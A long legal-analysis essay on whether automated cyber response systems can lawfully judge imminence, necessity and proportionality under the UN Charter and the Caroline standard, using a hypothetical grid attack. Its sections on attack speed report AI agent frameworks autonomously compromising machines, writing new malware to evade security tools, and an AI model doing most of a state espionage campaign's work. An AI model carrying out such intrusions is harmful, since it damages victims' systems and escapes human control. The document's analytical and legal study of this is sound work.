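# Can Automated Response Systems Lawfully Judge Imminence and Necessity at Machine Speed?

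## Automated cyber response and the rules on using force

An automated response system is software that detects a hostile cyber operation and acts against it without a person approving each action. Most sizeable organisations run one in some form, such as a mail server that quarantines infected attachments. These systems normally act only on their owner's network, and states may run them on their own networks largely as they choose.

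The legal difficulty begins when the software enters computers in another country. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence. That exception covers an armed attack that is under way or, on a disputed view, imminent. The defender must also have no reasonable means short of force (necessity) and must do no more than the defence requires (proportionality). Until now, ministers, commanders and their legal advisers have made these judgements. A cyber operation can be over before any of them has read the alert. That gives governments a reason to want software that strikes back without human approval, and it raises the question of whether software can apply the legal conditions.

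### How the software works

Sensors first record what happens on a network, including packets arriving from outside, log-ins, programs starting up, and commands going to industrial equipment. A classifier then sorts those records into harmless and hostile. It may look for signatures, which are patterns from known malicious code, or it may compare the traffic with a normal day's and score how unusual it is. Next, a rule or a model picks a response. A simple rule might disconnect any office laptop whose traffic scores above 0.95. Finally, the system carries out the response, the sensors record the result, and the cycle repeats.

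In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law*, a study for the Australian Army, Haataja (2024) gives firewalls and intrusion prevention systems as everyday examples. A firewall allows or blocks traffic according to preset criteria, usually without the user noticing. Some intrusion prevention systems also repair damage, for instance by removing infected files.

Newer systems can replace the rule with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes the loop that most of these "agents" run. The model drafts a plan, selects a tool such as code execution or a database query, runs it, evaluates the outcome and chooses the next step, sometimes using a stored memory of earlier steps. Attackers and defenders can both use this design, which lets an agent take dozens of actions in a row with no human input.

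The switch from rules to models makes automated systems harder for lawyers to review. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a technology assessment by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), distinguishes deterministic AI, which follows strict rules and gives predictable outputs, from nondeterministic AI, which may respond differently to identical inputs. A legal adviser can read all the rules before deployment, but can only test a model and look at a sample of what it does.

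The same software can also be used only to advise. It picks a response and recommends it to a person, and nothing happens until that person agrees. In some designs, the system announces what it will do and gives an operator a few seconds to cancel. These designs belong with the systems that act, because the action goes ahead without anyone's approval if the operator does nothing. One product can both act and advise, blocking traffic by itself but requiring permission to shut down a server.

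An acting system can still be under human control. Haataja treats autonomy as a form of control that people exercise in advance, by writing the instructions, setting the goal and deciding to activate the software. That seems right, and it moves the legal question earlier. If nobody judges the particular attack, any legal judgement must already be in the instructions.

### Four levels of response

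What an automated response system may lawfully do depends mostly on where its effects fall and how severe they are. Four levels cover the range:

1. Passive defence. The system acts on its own network only: it blocks traffic, deletes malware or isolates machines.
2. Gathering information abroad. The system follows the operation back through foreign computers to learn who is behind it, and leaves those computers working.
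3. Disruption abroad. The system stops a foreign computer from functioning, for example by shutting down the server that issues the attacker's commands.
4. Damage or injury abroad. The system breaks equipment or hurts people, for example by driving machinery outside its safe limits.

Disruption and damage are both counterattacks, or hack-backs in the slang of the trade.

Automated passive defence is routine. Haataja considers it lawful even when the traffic it blocks comes from a foreign state, since nothing happens on that state's territory. States also routinely spy on one another's networks, and few would treat the mere tracing of an attack as a breach of their sovereignty. There is much less public evidence of software that automatically traces attacks in response.

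Automatic disruption has been reported and rumoured since August 2014, when the former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden described a National Security Agency (NSA) program called MonsterMind to the magazine Wired. *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (Schneier, 2014) reproduces the key passage, in which software would constantly watch for traffic patterns that indicated a foreign cyberattack and block the attack from entering the country. Similar programs had existed for decades, but MonsterMind was new in that it would then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement".

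It is unclear whether this capability ever existed. Kim Zetter's companion article, *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously*, put it further off, as something the program "could one day" have. The rationale was that attackers can alter malicious code to get past a filter, so striking the source would do more to prevent the next attempt. Snowden did not specify whether the counterstrike would disable the attacking machine or only the malicious tools on it, which are legally quite different acts. He also objected to the idea, partly because attackers can make an operation appear to come from an innocent country. The public account still rests on the Snowden interview, so MonsterMind is good evidence that people inside a major cyber power had considered automatic counterattack, but not that anyone ever activated it.

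The nearest thing to a public demonstration was the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in which teams could not touch their programs once play began. According to Haataja, the winning program, Mayhem, found and patched holes in its own software and found and exploited holes in its rivals'. It also selected which teams to attack, which exploits to use, and which of its own flaws to leave unpatched for the time being, though all its effects were confined to the game.

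Automated responses that cause damage abroad exist only in hypotheticals, but software that causes damage without live human control already exists. Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010 and that press reports trace to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The computers there had no connection to the internet, so its makers had to build every step into the code beforehand. However, Stuxnet was an offensive weapon for one target that its makers had studied closely, while an automated response system has to deal with whatever attacks arrive.

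An operation can also shift from one level to another. Schneier quotes a second story from the same interview, which Snowden had heard from an intelligence officer. In 2012 NSA hackers tried to plant surveillance software in a core router at a large Syrian internet provider. They broke the router instead, which cut Syria off from the internet. If the story is accurate, an operation to gather information accidentally disrupted a whole country's internet access, even though skilled people were running it.

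### How fast attacks move

In late November and early December 2026, several governments warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", packages that let a language model run stages of an intrusion by itself. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that the Italian cybersecurity agency observed a system of six agents, one coordinating the other five, compromise large numbers of machines within hours. The agents worked in parallel without human help, and in some cases wrote new malicious code on the spot to get past security tools.

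Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed its first cases in the same period. Its notice of 24 November, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, gives no times, but says that agents often need "only a fraction of the time a human would need" to find and exploit a vulnerable system, and that they switch to other known methods when a defence stops them. The centre also counted almost twice as many such agents accessible over the internet as in October. The notice described every known attack as successful, but three days later Constantin (2026), in *Swiss cyber chief*, counted five attacks, of which three targeted infrastructure operators and two succeeded.

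*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports "numerous" incidents across federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. According to CISA, the frameworks use the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities as before, but faster and against more targets. If so, patching, stronger log-ins and exposing fewer machines to the internet still work, provided they are done in time.

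Humans now do only a small share of the work in an attack. Csernatoni and Pawlak recount a 2025 espionage campaign in which, by the AI company Anthropic's estimate, its model Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the work for a Chinese state-sponsored group and completed months of skilled effort in a few days. In November 2026 Google announced what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack, which it attributed to Russian-speaking hackers. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google also found such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Both companies sell the technology they describe, so their claims of "firsts" deserve some caution, but the government warnings are consistent with their accounts.

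Csernatoni and Pawlak also write that agentic AI shrinks detection timelines "from months to seconds", but the intrusions above ran for hours or days. Breaking into a network and finding the right machine still takes a while, even for agents. Once an intruder has planted something there, setting it off can take seconds. The argument for responding without a human is strongest at this later stage, but the figures governments have published mostly concern the earlier one.

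Defenders also use AI, more often to help people than to replace them. GAO says they use it to analyse network traffic, find vulnerabilities in source code and sift large volumes of network data. Tests of attacks against an active defence are scarce. Csernatoni and Pawlak cite one by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion but struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. That model dates from April 2026 and has successors, so the result is weak evidence of how a defence would fare now.

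US agencies differ on how much defending software should do alone. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA wants tighter access controls and "advance authorization", meaning permission given before the event. GAO's policy options include human authorization for consequential actions that an AI initiates and a rule-based fallback for when the AI fails. The two approaches can be compatible if containment on one's own network counts as inconsequential, but isolating part of a hospital or power station is hardly inconsequential. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues from the US Army's cyber institute at West Point judge in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that technical robustness, operators' trust and governance all remain underdeveloped.

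### The law on resorting to force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in 1996 that this ban applies whatever weapon is used, although its drafters had the weapons of the 1940s in mind. Many states therefore judge a cyber operation by its "scale and effects". If it destroys property or injures people as a physical weapon would, it is probably a use of force. Force is lawful in self-defence, or if the UN Security Council authorises it or the state on whose territory it is used consents.

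Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations". The right lasts until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and the defending state must immediately report its actions to the Council. Lawyers have long disputed whether the words "if an armed attack occurs" allow a state to act before the attack begins.

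On the prevailing view, not every "use of force" is an "armed attack", which is what permits a state to use force in self-defence. The ICJ drew this distinction in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and trained rebels against Nicaragua's government, and argued that it was defending El Salvador against Salvadoran rebels whom it accused Nicaragua of supplying. The court held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. Supplying rebels with weapons may be unlawful, and may even be a use of force, but it does not entitle any state to use force in self-defence. Most states accept this distinction, but the United States holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence.

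Suppose a hostile cyber operation burns out a single transformer. On the majority view, the victim has probably suffered a use of force but possibly not an armed attack. If it was not an armed attack, the victim may respond only with protests and other non-forcible measures. On the American view, the victim may respond with necessary and proportionate force. Two allies that hold these different views could therefore have to set different thresholds for a forcible response in identical software.

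There is also no numerical threshold for an armed attack that an automated system could be set to. Governments explain the threshold through extreme examples. New Zealand's is a cyber operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling, causing serious damage and loss of life. One of Britain's is an operation that disables air traffic control and causes a civilian aircraft to crash. These cases are easy to classify, but Haataja argues that in less obvious ones, the decision to call an operation an armed attack depends on political and strategic considerations as well as technical ones.

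A counterattack can also break the law without amounting to force. Each state has authority over the computers on its territory, and most states that have taken a position think a remote cyber operation can violate that sovereignty. France and Iran appear to treat any unauthorised penetration as a violation, while New Zealand denies that every intrusion is one. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule that an operation can breach. Some governments would therefore consider an automatic shutdown of a foreign server clearly unlawful, while others would consider it lawful if it coerced nobody.

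Haataja concludes from the general rules on state responsibility that a state breaches the ban on force or another state's sovereignty when its software causes the prohibited effects, even if the state did not intend them, as with a programming error. Only the separate ban on intervening in another state's affairs requires intent, because it concerns coercion.

Self-defence can make such effects lawful, but the conditions are demanding. Haataja imagines a system named Chaos that protects state A and strikes back at state B. Chaos would have to attribute the operation to state B, both in fact and in law, and determine that it was an armed attack that neither blocking the traffic nor any other peaceful measure would end. It would then have to keep its own force proportionate. Haataja thinks that programmers could code some of these thresholds from technical data, but that the political parts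 are not suited to coding.

Imminence and necessity belong to the law on resorting to force (*jus ad bellum*). International humanitarian law (*jus in bello*) separately regulates conduct once an armed conflict exists, and binds both aggressor and defender. The two are easily confused because both use the term "proportionality". In humanitarian law, it means comparing the civilian harm expected from an attack with the expected military advantage, whereas in self-defence it means comparing the response with what is needed to stop the armed attack. A counterattack that destroyed one military server and harmed no civilians would satisfy humanitarian law but still be illegal if deleting a file would have stopped the attack.

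States have debated autonomous weapons under a UN weapons convention since 2014, focusing on humanitarian law. Haataja notes that the parallel UN talks on cyber operations have largely ignored autonomy. Both sets of talks have largely overlooked machines that start the use of force, as opposed to those that fight in a war already going on.

### The grid case

In a hypothetical case, an automated response system guards state A's electricity grid. On day 0 it finds dormant malware in the grid's control network that could open circuit breakers, the switches that cut the current to a line. On day 30 the malware receives a command from a server in state C, and the breakers will open in 90 seconds. The malware's code resembles tools that state B has used before.

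The system can delete the malware, isolate the substations by cutting their control computers off from the network, or disable the server. Deleting and isolating are passive defence. Disabling the server is disruption abroad, and it would affect state C, which so far as anyone knows has done nothing except have the server on its territory.

Most of this scenario has happened somewhere. In December 2015, attackers opened breakers at Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. In Haataja's hypothetical, during a time of tension between states A and B, a system called Chaos also finds malware in state A's critical infrastructure that would let state B shut down power grids or open the floodgates of dams. The 90 seconds are an assumption, but a plausible one for malware that is already in place and needs only a signal.

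The system has a list of breakers but no information about casualties. An hour without light is a nuisance, but a long winter blackout that reaches hospitals and water pumps can kill, and only the second looks much like an armed attack. The system may also lack data on whether the malware still needs the server now that the command has arrived. An operator on shift might be able to read the alert and press a button within 90 seconds, but reaching a minister, or anyone in state C, would take longer.

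## What the Caroline standard requires

Lawyers who ask whether self-defence was urgent enough usually start from the Caroline standard. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, set it out in an April 1841 letter about a British raid. *The Diplomatic and Official Papers of Daniel Webster, While Secretary of State* (1848) prints that letter and the 1842 exchange that ended the dispute. Webster demanded that Britain show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The last phrase seems to fit a cyberattack with 90 seconds to run, as in the grid case. It could support or weaken the argument for letting a machine respond, depending on how one reads it.

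### The raid and the letters

In late 1837 militia put down a short rebellion in Upper Canada, then a British colony. The rebels fled to New York State, gathered recruits, and on 16 December occupied Navy Island, a British island in the Niagara River. An American steamer, the Caroline, brought them men and supplies. On the night of 29 December a British-Canadian force attacked the steamer at its mooring on the American shore, set it on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died.

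The dispute resumed in November 1840, when New York arrested a British-Canadian, Alexander McLeod, for murder and arson in the raid. Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, demanded his release, arguing that the raid was a public act, "planned and executed by persons duly empowered" by the colonial authorities. Webster agreed that individuals should not answer in court for their government's acts, but he denied that the raid was self-defence. He wrote that a state needs "a clear and absolute necessity" to commit hostile acts on the territory of a country at peace, and that Britain had to prove one.

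He also required Britain to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless. It had to show that the raiders could not have waited for daylight or tried to separate the innocent from the guilty, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough. Finally, it had to show that the raiders, even if they were entitled to cross the border, did "nothing unreasonable or excessive" on the other side.

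Lord Ashburton, Britain's envoy for this and several larger disputes, replied on 28 July 1842. He wrote that the two governments were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles" and argued about the facts. By 29 December 1837, the men on Navy Island numbered several hundred and had twelve cannon, and were firing them at people on the Canadian shore. Protests had achieved nothing, and an American militia regiment on a neighbouring island had watched without intervening. Ashburton asked Webster how long a man must wait for the authorities to stop an attacker who is striking at him with a long weapon from ground he has no right to enter.

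In his reply of 6 August, Webster repeated the standard and noted that the two sides disagreed only about how it applied to the facts. He dropped the complaint because Britain had admitted violating American territory and conceded that it should have apologised at the time. Nobody ever ruled on whether the raid met the standard, so the original case provides no agreed answer for calibrating an automated system.

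### The standard phrase by phrase

*Docking the Caroline* (Green, 2006) compares the wording of Webster's letter with what states have said and done since 1945, and finds that the modern law is looser than the letter in some places and more complicated in others.

Green divides the time requirement, "instant", into imminence, which is how close a threatened attack is, and immediacy, which is how soon the response follows an attack that has already happened. States have not applied immediacy strictly. Britain took 23 days to respond to the Argentine invasion of the Falklands in 1982, and most governments still accepted its response as self-defence. Green concludes that the need to respond must be immediate, but the response itself does not have to be.

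Green argues that current law does not require an attack to threaten the state's survival, or even its vital interests, though some writers read "overwhelming" that way. Argentina's occupation of the Falklands did not endanger the United Kingdom. In 1986 Zambia, Botswana and Zimbabwe repelled fairly minor South African incursions, and other states hardly questioned their right to do so. A blackout would therefore not have to bring down the state before force could be necessary.

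"Leaving no choice of means" makes force a last resort. Webster did not require a warning or protest that "would have been unavailing", so Green reads "no choice of means" as "no reasonable choice of means".

The requirement of proportionality derives from the ban on anything "unreasonable or excessive" in Webster's letter. Webster wrote that the necessity that justifies an act also limits it, but Green points out that the letter gives no method for calculating the limit. Most states compare the response with what is needed to end the attack, but many also consider whether its scale is similar to the attack's. When Israel fought Hezbollah in Lebanon in 2006, Russia and Israel both measured Israel's response against its defensive purpose but disagreed about whether it was proportionate. Two automated systems running the same rule could likewise give opposite answers if their makers assessed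 the threat differently.

Webster's questions about daylight and seizing the ship are easier to turn into instructions. Both concern whether a milder version of the same act would have been enough. In the grid case, a programmer could rank the options from mild to severe and forbid the system to disable the server in state C until it had tried to delete the malware and isolate the substations. The question about the innocent and the guilty is harder, because state C's server may also host a hospital's records, and the system could not tell that from the command the server sent.

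Neither negotiator thought such a list could be complete. Webster wrote that the extent of the right depends on "the circumstances of each particular case". Ashburton thought it "neither easy nor safe to attempt to define the rights or limits" of a plea of necessity. They were diplomats trying to settle a dispute, and vagueness suited them. Still, Webster, who wrote the standard, and Ashburton, who first accepted it, both treated it as a guide to judgement, which is some evidence against reading it as a checklist.

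### How a diplomatic letter came to be cited as law

Customary international law consists of rules that states follow consistently and accept as legally binding. It is unclear how one letter could create such a rule, and Occelli (2003) argues in *"Sinking" the Caroline* that it did not.

The historical objections are fairly strong. When Webster wrote, states claimed a vague and much wider right of "self-preservation". Britain had bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 to keep the Danish fleet from Napoleon, and the United States had sent forces into Spanish Florida in 1817 in the name of self-defence. Neither action would have passed Webster's test. Ashburton may have accepted the wording only to close the dispute. Later practice did not follow Webster's test either. In 1923 Italy bombed and occupied the Greek island of Corfu after the assassination of an Italian, and the ambassadors who handled the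 dispute found the occupation lawful without considering proportionality.

The Nuremberg trial of the Nazi leadership did much to establish the Caroline standard in modern law. The defendants argued that Germany had invaded Norway in 1940 to forestall an Allied landing. Forcese writes in *Remembering the Caroline* that this argument led to the first thorough treatment of self-defence after the war. The tribunal held that preventive action on foreign territory is justified only by an "instant and overwhelming" necessity, a phrase it took from the Caroline case. It found that Germany had wanted bases for attacking Britain and France, and had made its plans long before the Allies made theirs.

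The defendants also argued that Germany alone could judge whether it had needed to act. The tribunal rejected this argument, since a state that is the only judge of its own necessity has no legal limit. A contribution to the journal Justice similarly argues that the state has to decide for itself whether to act, but an impartial body should make the final decision on whether the action was legal.

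After Nuremberg, scholars cited the Caroline constantly, but governments rarely did. Green finds a handful of cases up to 2006. Israel invoked it for its 1976 hostage rescue at Entebbe in Uganda, and Iraq for its war with Iran in 1980. Ghana quoted Webster's words during the Cuban missile crisis without naming the ship. By 2006, the International Court of Justice had never cited the standard in a judgment, even in the Nicaragua case, where it was applying customary law and would have had every reason to mention the Caroline if it thought Webster's words stated that law.

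Green still thinks the critics ask the wrong question. He argues that the letter's legal weight in 1841 matters little, because states can turn an old formula into binding custom by adopting it later. States have adopted the letter's ideas of necessity and proportionality, though not Webster's exact words. Nearly every state that claims self-defence invokes these two requirements, and the court has repeatedly called them customary law. Green therefore treats the standard as a useful guide to the law but not as the law itself.

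Copying Webster's sentence into an automated response system's specification would give the wrong rule. Taken literally, "overwhelming" would block lawful responses, and "excessive" provides no measure of proportionality.

### Whether a state may act before an attack begins

Supporters of anticipatory self-defence, meaning force against an attack that is imminent but has not begun, stress that Article 51 calls self-defence an "inherent right". They argue that the Charter preserved an existing right that covered imminent attacks, as the Nuremberg tribunal assumed in its reasoning. They add that the article names one situation in which the right applies but doesn't exclude others. The jurist Rosalyn Higgins also made a practical argument about nuclear weapons, that common sense does not require a state to accept its fate passively before it may defend itself.

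Opponents reply that the words "if an armed attack occurs" would be pointless if a state could act without one. The Charter's main aim was to stop states from deciding for themselves when to use force, and a predicted attack is much easier to invent than a real one. States also seem wary of relying on a right to act first. When Israel struck first in the Six-Day War of 1967, it mainly claimed to be answering attacks that had already happened. It would have had less reason to do so if it had been confident that it had such a right.

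Both camps can cite the reaction to Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osiraq nuclear reactor in 1981. Almost every state that spoke condemned it. Ireland, Niger, Sierra Leone and China objected that the threat was not imminent, which suggests they might have viewed the bombing differently if it had been. Brazil, the Soviet Union and Pakistan objected to any self-defence against a mere threat. But Pakistan had cited "imminent danger" in 1948 to justify sending troops into Kashmir, so these statements may partly reflect the fact that Israel carried out the bombing.

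Green calls anticipatory self-defence controversial but arguably lawful. He considers force against more distant threats unlawful, although some governments and scholars have proposed looser tests of imminence. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, also describes the lawfulness of anticipatory self-defence as debated. He argues that if the right exists, states must interpret imminence as strictly as possible, which means the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time for anything other than force.

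The Caroline incident is an awkward precedent for either side. Green treats it as anticipatory self-defence because, in his view, the rebels had not yet attacked Canadian territory. But according to Ashburton, they had occupied a British island for thirteen days and were shelling the Canadian shore. If he was right, an attack was already under way and the raid was meant to cut off its supplies.

Many cyber cases may not depend on this dispute. Roscini counts an attack as under way once it has started, even before it causes damage, and the jurist Yoram Dinstein calls a response at that stage "interceptive" self-defence. In the grid case, the attack has arguably started once the command arrives on day 30. Even a state that rejects anticipatory self-defence could accept that, though it could still ask whether the blackout would be grave enough to count as an armed attack. Before day 30 the malware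 is dormant, so a counterattack would need the disputed right to act first. It would probably fail Roscini's strict version of that right, because nobody yet knows whether or when the command will come.

### "No moment for deliberation" and a machine

The phrase has two plausible readings, which lead to different views of automated response. On the threat reading, it describes a danger so close that waiting would mean suffering the harm. On the decision-maker reading, it describes someone who could have deliberated but has run out of time.

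The threat reading rests on three premises. First, in Webster's sentence, the necessity leaves no moment for deliberation, so the phrase describes the situation. Second, the law compares what the state did with the situation it faced, regardless of what its officials were thinking. Third, modern practice tests necessity and proportionality without a separate duty to deliberate. If all three hold, a machine's speed is no objection, and software that disables a server in the last five seconds before a disaster is in the same legal position as an officer who does so.

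However, speed does not make the counterattack lawful, and it can make it harder to justify. A faster defender has time to try more alternatives, so it will less often have "no choice of means". A human operator with 90 seconds may manage a single action. In that time, software could delete the malware, isolate the substations, and check whether the breakers still respond to the command. If isolation works in the fifth second, the defender no longer needs to touch state C's server.

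The threat reading also requires a starting point for measuring the time available to respond. If state A's operators left the malware in place for a month after finding it, they can hardly plead on day 30 that they had only 90 seconds. Ashburton faced a similar problem because thirteen days passed between the occupation of Navy Island and the raid. He used that interval in Britain's defence, since Britain had protested during it without success. A month spent trying to remove the malware, or asking state C to act against the server, would help state A in the same way.

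The decision-maker reading starts from the word "leaving", which suggests that events have taken something away. The reading works only if force normally requires deliberation, urgency can excuse its absence, and only an accountable person can deliberate in the relevant sense. Roscini provides some support when he writes that current legal frameworks "imply human judgment". Ashburton's own use of the phrase also provides some. The British officer expected to find the Caroline at Navy Island, but he came round the point in the dark and saw her moored on the American side. Ashburton wrote that this was a case with "no moment left for deliberation", so he was applying the phrase to a person who had a decision to make.

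If this reading is right, a government that removes people from the decision beforehand cannot blame events for their absence. A moderate version would let the system act alone only when no competent person could have been reached in time, while a strict version would never allow it. The difficulty with the strict version is that a person with no time to deliberate is not deliberating either, and it is not clear why their reflex should count for more than a program's response. The best answer is probably that a person can still recognise that something is wrong and hold back, as the officer could have done by turning his boats around. But this is an argument for a human veto, which takes much less time than deliberation and which the operator in the grid case could perhaps exercise within 90 seconds.

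Both readings must be consistent with the fact that Britain planned the raid. Fox used that word himself, and Ashburton explained that the raiders chose the time of night to limit the loss of life. If earlier planning ruled out self-defence, no organised military operation would qualify. The Nuremberg judgment suggests that a better test is the plan's purpose. Germany's old plans counted against its claim of self-defence because they showed that the invasion had another purpose. A program that does nothing until an attack starts and milder measures fail has a defensive purpose, even if someone wrote it long before the attack.

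Ashburton drew one distinction that causes trouble for automated response systems. He insisted that the expedition had set out to capture the ship on British ground, and that the need to enter American territory arose "from altered circumstances at the moment of execution". He evidently thought a planned attack on American soil would be harder to defend. But the designers of an automated counterattack system decide beforehand that it may enter foreign computers, possibly without knowing in which country, and nobody considers the altered circumstances when they arise.

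A sceptic could also argue that programming the rules in advance creates a dilemma for the state. If writing the rules counts as deliberation, the state had months for it and cannot claim that there was no moment for deliberation. If it does not count, nobody deliberated, and the state chose that arrangement. The dilemma arises only on the decision-maker reading, because the threat reading disregards whatever happened before the need arose. Anyone who adopts the decision-maker reading therefore has to ask whether a judgement about a whole class of attacks can stand in for a judgement about the particular attack.

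The threat reading seems stronger because it fits the grammar of the sentence and the way states have argued since 1945. Even if it is wrong, Green's findings mean that Webster's phrase is not a rule in its own right, so it cannot support a ban on machine counterattacks by itself. Opponents of automated response do better to argue from the current requirements of necessity and proportionality, as Roscini does when he says that such abstract and context-dependent notions would be very difficult to translate into code.

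On either reading, Webster leaves the burden of proof with the state that used force. After an automatic counterattack, state A would have to show what its system had detected, which milder measures it had tried, and why they had failed. If the system follows fixed rules, those rules and the system's logs may be enough to show this. If a language model chose the response, state A could show what the model did but would struggle to show why the model did it.

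## Imminence and what a machine could measure of it

A state that claims a right to act before an attack begins has to say how close the attack must be. Governments and scholars have proposed four main tests: closeness in time, the last-window test, a list of factors to weigh, and the prevention of threats that have not yet formed. The choice of test affects when an automated response system could act and what information it would need first. States that read Article 51 as requiring an attack already under way reject all four.

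### The competing tests

On the traditional view, an attack is imminent when it is about to start. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, trace this view to the Caroline letters. France takes a similar position on cyber operations. It would respond to one about to happen "in an imminent and certain manner" if the likely harm were serious enough, but it rejects force against attacks that are merely possible. Brazil and Germany have issued similar warnings.

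The best argument for a time limit is that an attacker can change its mind until the last moment, so early force will sometimes be used against an attack that would never have happened. The main objection is that a victim can rarely see a cyberattack coming, and the damage can follow almost at once. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential 2017 study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts thought this usually made the traditional standard unworkable in cyberspace. A NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia sponsored the study.

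Those experts preferred the last-window test. The American scholar Michael Schmitt, who edited the manual, had argued for it in 2003. In his version, a state may strike if it must act immediately to defend itself in any meaningful way and the aggressor "has irrevocably committed itself to attack". The manual's test is looser. It also requires that the victim would otherwise lose its chance of effective defence, but the attacker need only be "clearly committed" and could still back out.

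George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general, adopted almost the same words in a 2017 speech, which Australia later quoted in a submission to the UN. Brandis imagined a cyber operation that could kill many people and damage critical infrastructure, and that an attacker might launch in a split second. He thought it unreasonable to deny the victim any right to act before the launch.

The last-window test makes most sense when the chance to defend will disappear well before the attack. Suppose state B has ordered a missile strike for next month, but tomorrow it will move the launchers out of state A's reach. The traditional view requires state A to wait until it is defenceless, while the last-window test lets it act today.

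Brandis's own example fits the test less well. An army that has committed itself to an invasion spends weeks moving fuel, troops and field hospitals, which other states can observe. But a cyber attacker may commit and launch with the same keystroke, so there may be no evidence of commitment until the attack is under way. By then the victim no longer needs a right to act first.

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, disputes both the test's legal status and its wisdom in *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (Opinio Juris, 2025). He counts three states that have openly claimed a right to use force against attacks that are not close in time (the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia) and adds Israel as a probable fourth. He contrasts them with the 120 members of the Non-Aligned Movement, whose ministers declared in 2019 that Article 51 "is restrictive and should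 not be re-written or re-interpreted". Nicholas Tsagourias, who defends the test, argues that nobody should dismiss the views of a few states merely because others have not stated theirs. Heller replies that the Movement's members have stated theirs.

The count is good evidence that the last-window test is not customary law. But it is also evidence against the traditional test, because the Movement rejects any loosening of Article 51 in its statement. The African Union's 55 members take a similar position on cyber operations, calling anticipatory self-defence "controversial" and favouring a restrictive reading. A government that programmed the last-window test into its software would therefore be relying on a small minority view. Programming closeness in time instead would have more support, but much of the world would still object.

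The British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the Foreign Office, proposed a list of factors in 2012. His principles concerned attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda, and they tell a state to consider:

- how immediate the threat is, and of what kind
- how probable an attack is
- whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of attacks
- how much harm it would do
- whether the state will have later chances to defend itself effectively with less harm to others.

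A state does not need to know where the attack will happen or exactly what form it will take. The US government endorsed these factors in 2016, and Britain's attorney-general, Jeremy Wright, did so in a speech in January 2017.

The list resembles how officials reason, and it suits threats from enemies who plan in secret. Its weakness is that it sets no weights or pass mark. Suppose a programmer scores the five factors from 0 to 1, and gets 0.1 for immediacy, 0.5 for probability, 0.8 for pattern, 0.9 for harm and 0.3 for the lack of later chances. The average is 0.52, but it falls to 0.45 if the programmer counts immediacy twice. With a pass mark of 0.5, the attack would count as imminent under the first weighting but not the second. No government has published the numbers it would use.

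Prevention allows force the earliest. The Bush administration's 2002 National Security Strategy, issued a year after the September 11 attacks, called for adapting the idea of an imminent threat to terrorists and to states seeking weapons of mass destruction. It argued that a greater threat makes a stronger case for acting early, even when the time and place of the attack are uncertain. This argument depends on expected harm. If an attack could destroy a city, even a small chance of it may seem worse than the harm a strike would cause.

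The same calculation would justify attacking almost any well-armed rival, and the rival could make it too. Preventive self-defence has little legal support, even in Washington. According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, the United States has never adopted it as a legal theory, and based the 2003 invasion of Iraq on breaches of a Security Council ceasefire resolution. When the United States joined the Council's condemnation of the Osiraq bombing in 1981, it said that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" did not by itself justify force.

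### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes on 13 June 2025, and nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in "the last window of opportunity" to stop Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. The US government claimed collective self-defence, meaning the defence of another state, against the threat that Iran's nuclear programme posed to Israel (United States Mission to the United Nations, *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, 2025). In a reply circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran called this a "false pretence of pre-emptive self-defence".

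Scholars disagreed along the same lines. *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law*, published by West Point's Lieber Institute, defended the strikes as a lawful response to an imminent attack. The institute also published *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), which took the opposite view.

The strikes also led Schmitt to loosen his own test. In 2022, when he rejected Russia's claim of self-defence against Ukraine, he listed three elements: the capability to attack, a decision to attack, and a need to act now or lose the chance. In June 2025 nobody claimed that Iran could already attack Israel with a nuclear weapon, but Schmitt argued that, with weapons so destructive, capability could include "the likelihood of near-term acquisition". He pointed out that Iran could assemble a bomb quickly and in secret, then store it underground where few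 weapons could reach it.

Heller asks whether "near-term" means a week, a month or a year, and how likely the acquisition has to be. He also notes the odd result that a state without bombs that can penetrate deep bunkers would gain the right to strike earlier than a state with them, because it cannot wait as long. Schmitt's worry about hidden weapons is real, but once capability includes the prospect of acquiring it, the test is hard to distinguish from prevention. The evidence that Iran had decided on a nuclear attack was even weaker.

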